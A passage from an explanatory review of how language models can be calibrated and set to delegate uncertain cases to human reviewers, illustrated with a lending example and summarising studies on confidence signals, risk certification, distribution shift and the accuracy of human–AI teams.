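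Shen recommends Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, a and b, to answers already marked right or wrong:

ĉ = σ(a × logit(c) + b)

Here logit(c) is the logarithm of c/(1 − c), and σ turns the result back into a probability. The slope a stretches or compresses the scale, and b shifts it. For example, with a = 0.5 and b = −0.5, a stated confidence of 99% becomes 86%, and 95% becomes 73%.

The shift, b, matters for very overconfident models. Temperature scaling has no shift, so it can lower a confidence of 95% towards 50% but never below it. If a model always states more than 50% and is right less than half the time, temperature scaling can't bring its expected calibration error below 0.5 minus its accuracy. Qwen2.5-0.5B was right on 22.4% of one set of questions, so its minimum error was 0.276, and the best temperature left an error of 0.283. This limit affected eight of the 22 model and task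 combinations in Shen's study.

Platt scaling removed the problem without making the models more useful to a lender. On school science questions, it cut Gemma 3 1B's calibration error from 0.687 to 0.030. But the model was right only 25.5% of the time, and its AUROC was 0.516, so the calibrated scores correctly show that it is nearly always guessing.

Isotonic regression, another common method, fits a step function instead of a smooth curve. It calibrated about as well, but it gave many different scores the same value, reducing an average of 20 confidence levels to about five. The lender would then have only those few thresholds to choose from.

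### Comparing signals at a stated delegation rate

The shape of the curve depends on the signal used to rank the cases. For models that reason before answering, the easiest signal to obtain is the length of the reasoning, since a model tends to write more on questions that are hard for it. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Fail Fast, or Ask*, gave three such models 500 of the hardest questions in the MATH benchmark. To delegate 10% of the questions, they set a token cutoff that 90% of responses stay below and send the questions with longer responses to a human expert, who they assume answers instantly and perfectly. They compare the model's error rate on the questions it keeps with its error rate on all the questions.

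Delegating the 7.5% of questions with the longest reasoning to people cut Qwen3 235B-A22B's error rate from about 3% to under 1%. Delegating 20% cut DeepSeek R1's error rate from about 6% to 3%. The method did not help OpenAI's o3. Zellinger and Thomson speculate that OpenAI's optimisation of the thinking process weakened the link between reasoning length and question difficulty.

The improvement for Qwen3 is based on few errors. The model got 14 of the 500 questions wrong. The rule seems to have caught about ten of those errors by delegating 37 or 38 questions, whereas delegating the same number at random would have caught one.

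Models choose to reason for longer on hard questions, but making a model reason for longer often improves its accuracy, so cutting the reasoning short would not make the answers better. *U-Space* (2026) also found that the reasoning lengths for right and wrong answers overlap heavily, and that models differ in how much they typically write, so a length cutoff that works for one model may be useless for another.

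In *HARISSA*, Alkiek, Lee and colleagues (2026) work with small models on local hardware, where a difficult question can go to a person but not to a larger model in the cloud. They fine-tune the model so that its activations at the last token of an answer reflect whether the answer is right. A simple classifier turns these activations into a probability of being right, which they calibrate on separate questions. Qwen 3.5 4B first answers directly. If that answer's probability of being right is too low, the model reasons at length and answers again. If the second answer also scores too low, the question goes to a person.

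On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the system delegated 8.7% of 1,273 test questions. Wrong answers fell from 14.3% to 9.7% of all questions, a relative reduction of 32%. The error rate on the questions it did not delegate was 10.6%.

Alkiek and colleagues also compared signals on identical answers, which is a fairer test than comparing whole systems. On BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, delegating 10% of questions left wrong answers on 4.9% when the rule used Alkiek and colleagues' probability, 7.6% when it used the probability of the answer's text, and 7.9% when it used a confidence token trained with Self-REF. Their signal did best in five of six comparisons at this delegation rate.

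The third signal is stated confidence, which requires only the text of the reply. When Qwen2.5-14B answered TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to attract common misconceptions, Shen's rule kept only 43.6% of the questions, and risk fell from 21.5% to 14.2%.

The table compares these results. The share of errors captured is calculated from the published figures, and the last column shows the most that any ranking could capture with the same number of delegations.

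| Signal, model and questions | Delegated | Risk before and after | Errors captured | Possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning length, Qwen3 235B-A22B, MATH | 7.5% | 2.8%, under 1% | about 70% | 100% |
| Reasoning length, DeepSeek R1, MATH | 20% | 5.8%, about 3% | about 60% | 100% |
| HARISSA, Qwen 3.5 4B, MedQA | 8.7% | 14.3%, 10.6% | 32% | 61% |
| HARISSA, Qwen 3.5 4B, MedMCQA | 23.7% | 31.5%, 22.8% | 45% | 75% |
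| HARISSA, Qwen 3.5 4B, BBH | 4.2% | 11.3%, 7.7% | 35% | 37% |
| Stated confidence, Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 56.4% | 21.5%, 14.2% | 71% | 100% |

These rows don't establish that reasoning length is a better signal than HARISSA's probability, because Qwen3 made so few errors that delegating 7.5% of the questions could have caught them all, while on MedQA even a perfect ranking would have missed 39% of the errors. On BBH, over 90% of the questions HARISSA delegated were ones the model had got wrong. HARISSA required labelled training questions from the same benchmark (about 10,000 for MedQA), whereas reasoning length requires none. Stated confidence is clearly a weak signal here, because random delegation at the same rate would have caught 56% of the errors.

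A good signal can still fail if its threshold is set for another purpose. In a second set-up, Alkiek and colleagues ran four sizes of Qwen 3.5 in turn, from smallest to largest, and used one threshold both for moving to the next size and for delegating to a person. Any answer accepted from the first three sizes had already passed the threshold, so only an answer from the largest could go to a person. On MedQA and MedMCQA, no question reached the largest model, so the system delegated nothing, although 18.2% and 39.8% of its answers, respectively, were wrong.

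### Certifying a threshold

A lender that chooses a threshold using past applications measures the risk only on those applications, where it may be low by luck. Shen's method instead sets an upper limit on the risk, and this limit holds with a chosen probability. The study covers eleven models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered questions from TruthfulQA and from ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, and gave its confidence in each answer as a whole number.

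Before running the models, Shen found that the correct option came first in all 817 TruthfulQA questions, so a model that always chose the first option would have scored perfectly. Shen therefore shuffled the options.

For each model and task, the method uses 200 questions with known answers:

1. Fit Platt scaling to the stated confidences.
2. List every distinct confidence value as a candidate threshold. For each one, count the questions it would keep (n) and the wrong answers among them (k).
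3. Calculate an upper limit on the true risk at each threshold.
4. Choose the lowest threshold whose limit is within the lender's risk budget, since that threshold keeps the most cases.
5. If no threshold qualifies, delegate everything.

Step 3 uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard limit for an unknown error rate:

R(τ) ≤ BetaInv(1 − δ; k + 1, n − k)

BetaInv is the inverse of the beta distribution, and δ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong, which Shen sets at 5%. The limit is the error rate at which the chance of k or fewer errors in n cases is δ. If a threshold keeps 100 applications and five are wrong, the observed risk is 5%, but the limit is 10.2%.

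Trying many thresholds makes it more likely that one looks good by chance, so Shen divides δ by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates, the limit in this example rises to 14.4%. A lender that accepts at most 10% risk would have to reject the threshold, even though the observed risk is 5%.

With a budget of 20%, only three of the 22 combinations received a threshold. On ARC, Qwen2.5-14B kept 99.8% of the questions with a risk of 8.1% on the test questions, and Qwen2.5-7B kept 93.3% with a risk of 10.8%. Both would have met the budget without delegating anything. The third combination was Qwen2.5-14B on TruthfulQA, where its overall error rate was 21.5% and delegation brought it within the budget. With a budget of 10%, no combination received a threshold.

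A refusal to set a threshold can have two causes, which need different remedies. Llama 3.1 8B got about half of the TruthfulQA questions wrong, with an AUROC of 0.519. Its curve is nearly flat, so a larger calibration set would not help, and the lender would need a better signal or a better model. Gemma 3 12B got only 10.8% of the ARC test questions wrong but still received no threshold at a 20% budget. It presumably did worse on the 200 calibration questions, in which case using more calibration questions might have been enough.

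Certifying a low risk takes a lot of data. With 20 candidate thresholds, certifying a risk of 10% takes at least 57 kept questions with no errors, and certifying 1% takes at least 597. Zellinger and Thomson observed a risk of under 1% for Qwen3, but their 500 questions were too few to certify it. Even with one threshold fixed in advance, four errors in 462 kept questions give an upper limit of about 2% on the risk.

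*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) applies a similar limit to any measure of uncertainty a developer supplies. But the limit applies to the average risk across all the cases the model keeps, so a low risk on salaried applicants can hide a high risk on self-employed ones.

*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* tries to prevent this by setting a separate threshold for each predicted outcome. It uses 1,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, which found a violation in about 90% of them. The system, which used word frequencies rather than a language model, had to be 95% accurate on the cases it decided alone. It decided only 14% of cases and got 96.8% of those right. Over 200 random splits of the data, its error rate on "violation" exceeded the limit in 1.5% of splits, fewer than the 5% allowed, but its error rate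 on the rare "no violation" outcome did so in 46%.

The paper attributes the failures to the small number of "no violation" cases for calibration. But when data are scarce, a valid limit should make the method certify nothing rather than fail more often. The procedure may not have corrected fully for the choice among thresholds, or the test halves may have contained so few of these cases that a single error pushed the error rate above 5%.

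### When the cases change

All of these guarantees assume that future cases resemble the calibration cases. Shen tested what happens when they don't by choosing thresholds on ARC and applying them to TruthfulQA with a risk budget of 20%. All five models tested exceeded the budget, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Calibrating each task separately reduced Gemma 3 12B's excess from 12.6 points to 0.9, but coverage fell from 99% to 35%. Llama 3.1 8B's excess stayed at about 30 points. Recalibration can correct for a shift in confidence scores, but it can't improve how well those scores rank correct answers above wrong ones.

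In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested smaller changes on models that choose from a list of options. For a lender, these changes would be like applications from an unfamiliar industry, a recession that alters the share of bad loans, a kind of request that no option covers, and reworded options. They certified thresholds to keep the risk at or below 10%, with a 10% chance of failure, on familiar data and on two kinds of unfamiliar data. They then counted how often the risk exceeded 10% in 27 tests on other changed data.

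When the rule ranked cases by the probability of the top option, the risk exceeded the target in 5 to 15 tests. When it used a score trained to predict errors from several signals, including how evenly the model spread its probability, the range was 3 to 5. About three failures would have been normal if the guarantee had still applied. Saeed and colleagues state that no guarantee is possible for changes the calibration data did not include. These counts also don't measure coverage, which matters because a rule that delegates everything never exceeds a risk target.

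A lender can at least watch for changes. Saeed and colleagues compare the mix of predicted outcomes among the last 50 cases with the usual mix. This test detected 95–99% of changes in how common each outcome was. Methods based on confidence or on the model's internal representation of the input had missed these changes. If the model normally approves half of all applications and suddenly approves 80%, the lender has a reason to recalibrate even though the model is as confident as before.

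Changing how the model is run can matter as much as changing the cases. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched the reasoning mode of Qwen3-8B on and off. With reasoning off, the higher the probability of the answer's tokens, the more likely the answer was to be right. Turning reasoning on reversed this relationship. A lender that turned reasoning on but kept its old rule would therefore send the wrong files to the officer.

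### Confident errors

A rule that delegates the least confident cases can't catch an error the model makes with high confidence. Suppose the 200 errors in the earlier example were instead split 70, 40, 30, 20 and 40 across the five groups, from least to most confident. Risk falls to 16.3% at 80% coverage and 15% at 60%, stays at 15% at 40%, and rises to 20% when the model keeps only its most confident fifth. A lender with a risk budget of 10% has no usable threshold, and no strictly increasing calibration map will produce one.

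Such errors can arise because the model lacks a fact and doesn't detect that it is missing. For example, a lender might count anyone who has changed jobs in the past year as "unstable", while the model assumes a more ordinary meaning. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Flash on 456 synthetic questions of this kind. The model's stated confidence and the disagreement among ten sampled answers each separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only about 0.62. A second model's confidence flagged errors well once the prompt included the definition, although adding the definition also changed which answers were wrong.

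Agreement between samples is particularly vulnerable to repeated mistakes. Althoubi reports that in work by Tan and colleagues (2025), a measure of disagreement had an AUROC of 0.88 for errors that varied between samples but only 0.46, worse than chance, for errors that did not. Reasoning seems to make repeated errors more common. Two wrong answers by Qwen3-8B to the same GPQA-Diamond question matched 65% of the time with reasoning off and 77% with it on. But reasoning also made the model wrong less often, so a lender could still benefit overall.

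Changes in the data can cause a model to make errors with high confidence instead of low confidence. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) studied models that interpret geospatial data, not language models. On ordinary data, withholding the least confident 10% of predictions raised accuracy on the rest. As the researchers made the data less like the training data, this gain shrank to zero, and for the most overconfident models, withholding predictions lowered accuracy.

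Finding confident errors requires checking cases the rule would keep. In *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025) calibrate confidence on 100 examples, then adjust the thresholds as a human expert supplies correct answers. But the expert supplies them only for cases the system has handed over, so this feedback won't reveal whether confident answers have started to go wrong.

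*Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) adds random checks. Under its rule, an agent always asks for help when a score of how useful help would be is above a threshold, and also in a small random share of the remaining cases. If a random check finds a miss, meaning a case below the threshold that needed help, the rule lowers the threshold so that the agent asks more often. If a case above the threshold needed help, the rule raises the threshold slightly. With a 5% checking rate, each miss found represents about 20 misses, so the rule counts it 20 times.

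This procedure limits the share of cases needing help that the model handles alone. If the reviewer is always right, that share is 100% minus the error capture rate. The guarantee holds even if the cases change, but it applies to the average over a long sequence, so many errors can pass before the threshold adjusts to a sudden change. In tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash on diagnosis, household planning, mathematics and questions about tables, Kiyani and colleagues found that the procedure led to far fewer requests for help than letting the model decide when to ask, with a similar or lower share of misses.

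Random checks remove few errors directly. Suppose the lender keeps 800 of its 1,000 applications at a risk of 13.8%, which means about 110 errors. If the officer also reads a random 5% of those 800, the 40 files will contain five or six errors on average. Finding twelve would be strong evidence that the risk has risen above 13.8%.

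## What the human reviewer adds

The 75% delegation threshold depends on a loan officer who never makes mistakes. If the officer is right with probability h, delegating a file has an expected cost of

c_ℓ + (1 − h)c_w,

the price of the review plus the expected cost of the officer's own error. Keeping the file costs (1 − p)c_w, where p is the model's chance of being right. Delegating is cheaper when

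h − p > c_ℓ/c_w.

The model should delegate a file only when the officer's chance of being right exceeds its own by more than the review cost divided by the error cost. If an error costs as much as four reviews, this margin is 25 percentage points. With an officer who is right 90% of the time, the model should therefore delegate files on which its own chance of being right is below 65%. With an officer who is right 60% of the time, this threshold falls to 35%. A calibrated model that picks the likelier of "approve" and "reject" always has at least a 50% chance of being right, so it should delegate nothing to that officer.

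*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) applies this rule to models that can consult an expert. If the expert is right 80% of the time and consulting deducts x from the score, consulting raises the expected score when the model's confidence is below 0.8 − x. Four of the test conditions raise the expert's accuracy and the deduction together, so that consulting is worth the same as in a condition with a less accurate expert and a smaller deduction. A model that follows the rule would ask equally often in both. As the title indicates, models asked for help even when it was certain to lower their score.

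The lender also has to find out what h is. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) notes that a system generally doesn't learn how an expert would have done on cases it never sent. The lender sees the officer's work only on the delegated files, which may be harder than the rest.

### The accuracy of model and officer together

Model A decides 950 of the 1,000 applications and gets 780 of them right. An officer who is right on 90% of the other 50 adds 45 correct decisions, for a total accuracy of 82.5%. Model B gets 670 of its 750 right, and the officer adds 225 from the other 250, for 89.5%. The table also gives a combined total of reviews and errors for each model, counting each error as four reviews.

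| Officer's accuracy on delegated files | A: accuracy | A: cost | B: accuracy | B: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 83.0% | 730 | 92.0% | 570 |
| 90% | 82.5% | 750 | 89.5% | 670 |
| 60% | 81.0% | 810 | 82.0% | 970 |

Without delegation, accuracy is 80% and the cost is 800. An officer who is right 60% of the time raises accuracy slightly, because the models would have done worse on the delegated files (40% for A and 52% for B). But the reviews cost more than the errors they prevent. Delegation saves money only if the officer is right on more than 65% of A's delegated files or 77% of B's. If the officer is right less than 80% of the time, A is cheaper than B, although B is better at recognising its own errors.

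Calculating these gains from an officer's overall accuracy can overstate them. Suppose the officer is right on 97.5% of the files that the model gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong, for an overall accuracy of 90%. On B's delegated files, where the model makes more errors, the officer is right only 79.5% of the time. Total accuracy is then 86.9% instead of 89.5%, and the cost is 775, barely less than with no delegation.

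In this example, the officer corrects 72 of the 120 errors that B delegates and leaves 48 wrong. The officer's decisions don't affect B's error capture rate of 60%, which compares the delegations with B's own answers. This is appropriate for a test of calibration, since B was right to doubt all 120 decisions. A tester who wants to know how much the delegations improve the final decisions should report separately how many captured errors the officer corrected and how many of B's right answers the officer changed to wrong ones. If the prompt described the officer's weaknesses, delegating the 48 decisions that stayed wrong may have been a poor choice, but it still isn't evidence of overconfidence.

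### Why a calibrated model is not enough

*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* considers predictors calibrated within groups of cases, which can be as coarse as "all applications" or as fine as a single file. It proves that, leaving review costs aside, a calibrated delegation rule makes the fewest errors only if its groups are fine enough to separate the cases where the reviewer is more likely to be right from those where the model is.

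Suppose a calibrated model is right on 70% of applications from salaried people and 70% of those from the self-employed, and the two groups are equally large. The officer is right on 55% of the salaried applications and 90% of the self-employed ones, or 72.5% on average. A rule based only on the officer's average sends every application to the officer and reaches 72.5% accuracy. A rule based on both figures sends only the self-employed applications and reaches 80%. Improving the model's calibration would not help the first rule, because the model's confidence is already correct and the rule lacks the officer's accuracy on each group.

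The more precisely a rule captures the officer's strengths, the closer it comes to being able to do the officer's job. The paper points out that the officer may then be unnecessary.

People are most useful when they know something the model doesn't, but a delegation rule may be unable to predict when they will. Suppose the officer calls every applicant whose file is delegated but reaches only half of them. The officer is right 95% of the time after a conversation and 55% of the time otherwise. The average is 75%, so a model that is right 80% of the time should keep every file. If the rule could identify in advance which applicants would answer, delegating only their files would raise overall accuracy to 87.5%. But nothing in the file shows who will answer, so a rule that reads only the file can't gain the extra 7.5 points.

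For such situations, the paper favours combining the person's answer with the model's probabilities rather than choosing between them. But combining them requires a person to judge every case, so it doesn't reduce the number of reviews. The theorem also assumes that both the person and the model are calibrated. The paper's experiments with human judgements concern combination, not delegation.

### How often people are right when the model is wrong

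*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a good rule could gain. The researchers collected 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering specialist knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and the detection of deception. GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and they used its most common answer. Three to five people recruited online also answered each question and rated their confidence.

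The researchers left out one source of questions because the model got 98.3% of them right. They used 634 of the remaining 1,586 questions to calibrate the model's and the people's confidence and to choose thresholds. They used the other 952 to test rules for choosing between the model's answer and the people's majority answer. The model was right on 68.9% of the test questions and the majority on 49.9%. The best rule was right on 69.3%, which is 0.4 points, or about four questions, better than the model alone.

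People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect choice between their answers would have raised accuracy only to about 78%. The rules achieved about a twentieth of that possible gain and kept the model's answer at least 93% of the time. Confidence did not predict where people would do better, and on the deception questions it did not separate the model's right answers from its wrong ones at all.

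A delegation rule can have a good error capture rate and still lower total accuracy. On 122 test questions where the model was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time, and people working without help were right 28.4% of the time. About 62% of the model's answers to these questions were wrong, compared with 31% overall, so a rule that delegated them would score well on error capture. But replacing the model's answers with those people's answers would have lowered total accuracy.

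The participants were not experts, and specialists might have done much better on the scientific questions. The researchers estimate that the study had only about a 5% chance of detecting a gain as small as 0.4 points, so the true gain could be zero.

Several of the same researchers took part in a follow-up, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026). It used 3,957 items from eight datasets, with tasks such as judging whether a software agent's plan is unsafe or whether a model is lying. The researchers deliberately chose tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%, which leaves people more room to help than they would have in much ordinary work.

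Here, the most common answer among three unassisted raters was right on 62.5% of items, nearly as often as Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, at 65.3%. The raters' answer was right and Sonnet's wrong on 12.7% of items, so choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have raised accuracy to 78.0%. Sonnet's and Google's Gemini's errors also overlapped more with each other than with the raters' errors, so a human reviewer could add more than a second model.

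The rules still failed to find these items. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal, calibration method and human–model pairing. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the human or the model alone, whichever was better. Rescaling the confidence scores reduced their calibration error but did not reliably make them better at identifying errors.

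Their figures also show how selective a model must be when its reviewer is fallible. Let e be the share of delegated cases that the model would get wrong, a the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and b the share of the others that the reviewer spoils. Delegation then pays when

e × a − (1 − e) × b > c_ℓ/c_w.

In the comparison with Sonnet, people corrected about 37% of the model's wrong answers (a) and spoiled about 24% of its right ones (b). At those rates, delegation would raise accuracy if more than 39% of the delegated cases were errors. If avoiding one error is worth the effort of four reviews, that share would have to exceed 81% to justify the reviewing, compared with 25% for a perfect reviewer. B's 48% would be far too low. The calculation assumes that people correct and spoil answers at the same rates whichever cases the rule delegates. Results on the questions where the model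 was least confident in Xu and colleagues' study suggest that people may do worse on the cases a model hands over.

### Sending guidance with the case

A model can pass its own view to the reviewer along with the file. In *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, Strong, Men and Noble (2025) had a language model read reports of spinal scans and decide whether the spine was narrowed at particular points. They gave the 30 least certain of its 540 predictions to 20 biomedical researchers who were not spine specialists. Each participant answered first. Those who disagreed with the model then saw its probability and its main reasons for and against the diagnosis, and could change their answer.

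Every participant became more accurate with guidance, and on average the guided participants were also more accurate than the model. Whether they changed their answers depended on whether the model was right, so they did not simply defer to it. But each question had only two possible answers, so a participant and the model agreed whenever both were wrong. No guidance appeared when they agreed, so this kind of guidance can't fix errors that the model and the reviewer share.

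Giving reviewers guidance before they answer can lead them to share more of the model's errors. Xu and colleagues showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, for the questions on which it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. On questions the model got right, it rose by 17.4 points. On those the model got wrong, it rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. Most of the improvement therefore came from people adopting right answers that the model would have given anyway.

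Shi and colleagues tried to prevent this by showing raters three candidate answers in random order and hiding the model's confidence. On items that Sonnet got wrong, raters were 36.7% accurate without help and 20.6% accurate with the candidates. Accuracy on these items fell similarly, from 36.2% to 21.8%, with a second method in which Gemini split the task into smaller questions and usually filled in the answers. Overall accuracy changed little, at 62.5% without help, 61.7% with the candidates and 64.5% with the smaller questions, because assisted raters did better on items the model got right. With the candidates, the share of all items on which people could correct Sonnet fell from 12.7% to about 7%.

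These comparisons don't prove that the assistance caused the drop, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge. The models also had web search when they answered two of the datasets alone, but not when they assisted people, so some of their advice was probably worse than the answers they gave alone. Shi and colleagues suggest asking for the person's judgement before showing any advice, as Strong and colleagues did, or showing evidence without the model's verdict.

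The reviewer's accuracy depends partly on what the model sends. If model B sends only the file and the officer gets it wrong, the officer made the mistake alone. If B also recommends approval and the officer wrongly follows the recommendation, B contributed to the error even though it was right to delegate. A tester can tell these cases apart by giving the same delegated files to some officers with B's recommendation and to others without it.

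### When reviewers have little time

A reviewer who recognises an error can't always correct it. Park and colleagues account for this when choosing which answers to review if only 20% can be reviewed. They tested two rankings on financial and scientific answers. One used only the estimated risk that an answer was wrong. The other multiplied this risk by how easily a reviewer could correct the answer from the evidence and by how serious the error would be. The full formula also divides by the cost of a review, which was the same for every answer.

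Both rankings sent nearly as many wrong answers to review as the budget allowed, leaving 60.5% and 60.0% of them unreviewed. Out of 360 wrong answers, the risk ranking led to about 43 corrections and the second ranking to about 102, leaving 88.1% and 71.6% uncorrected. The second ranking sent almost every altered number to review but no answers that overstated the scope of a finding, because the evidence rarely determines a single correction for those. As a result, it left more of the serious errors unreviewed than the risk ranking did.

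No people took part in this test. Fixed rules determined whether the evidence allowed a correction. The second score gives a system no credit for sending an error for review if the rules could not correct it. That is too strict for a lender, because an officer who can't work out the right decision may still stop a wrong one from reaching the applicant. Park and colleagues deliberately leave such interventions out of their score.

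When the queue is full, reviewing one file also means leaving another unread. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies experts with limited capacity and treats the penalty for handing over a case as dependent on the state of the queue. Suppose the officer has time for only 100 of B's 250 files. If the officer is right on 90% of B's delegated files, where B would be right on 52%, each review prevents 0.38 errors on average. Reviewing a file that the officer can't improve therefore uses up the officer's time and leaves an average of 0.38 preventable errors in the file that goes unread.

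### Learning from reviewers' corrections

A lender with records of past reviews can train a rule to predict when the officer will overrule the model. *Knowing What You Know* does this for an accounting service, where bookkeepers check how a model has categorised business transactions. Over six months, 483 bookkeepers made 541,621 checks and left the model's prediction unchanged in 71% of them. The researchers trained a second model to estimate the chance that a bookkeeper would confirm a prediction, using features such as the first model's confidence, past confirmation rates for the same vendor, and how unusual the amount was.

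They tested the trained rule on past transactions from businesses it had not seen. Bookkeepers had corrected 92.5% of the 20% of transactions with the lowest estimates. The rule would have automatically accepted 29.1% of all corrected transactions, compared with 36.3% for a rule that used the first model's raw confidence. Based on these figures, even a perfect ranking would have accepted about 23%, so the trained rule came close to the best possible result for this number of reviews.

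The training labels record what a bookkeeper did, not whether the category was correct. If the model is wrong and the bookkeeper would confirm the mistake, the label marks the model's answer as right, and the rule learns not to delegate such cases. This avoids reviews that would have changed nothing, but the labels are a misleading measure of calibration, because a model that doubted its wrong answer and delegated the case would be marked as delegating unnecessarily. If a bookkeeper instead changes a right answer to a wrong one, the rule gets credit for catching an error that didn't exist.

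The researchers judged corrections by whether a different reviewer later overturned them. They looked at bookkeepers who rarely revised their own decisions, and analyzed each bookkeeper-client pair separately. In 1,211 pairs, at least 85% of corrections stood, with an average of 99.2%. In the other 577, the average was 5.2%. Dividing the pairs by this rate guarantees some gap, but hardly one this large. The second group scored slightly higher on a combined measure of speed, consistency and few revisions, so a lender could not identify its unreliable officers by how decisively they work.

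Whether a correction survives is an imperfect test too, because a wrong correction survives if the next reviewer makes the same mistake or if nobody checks it again. The LendingClub applications have a related weakness, because an officer who shares the lender's habits will match its recorded decisions and seem accurate even where those habits are bad. Repayment records would give a more independent standard, but they exist only for loans the lender approved.
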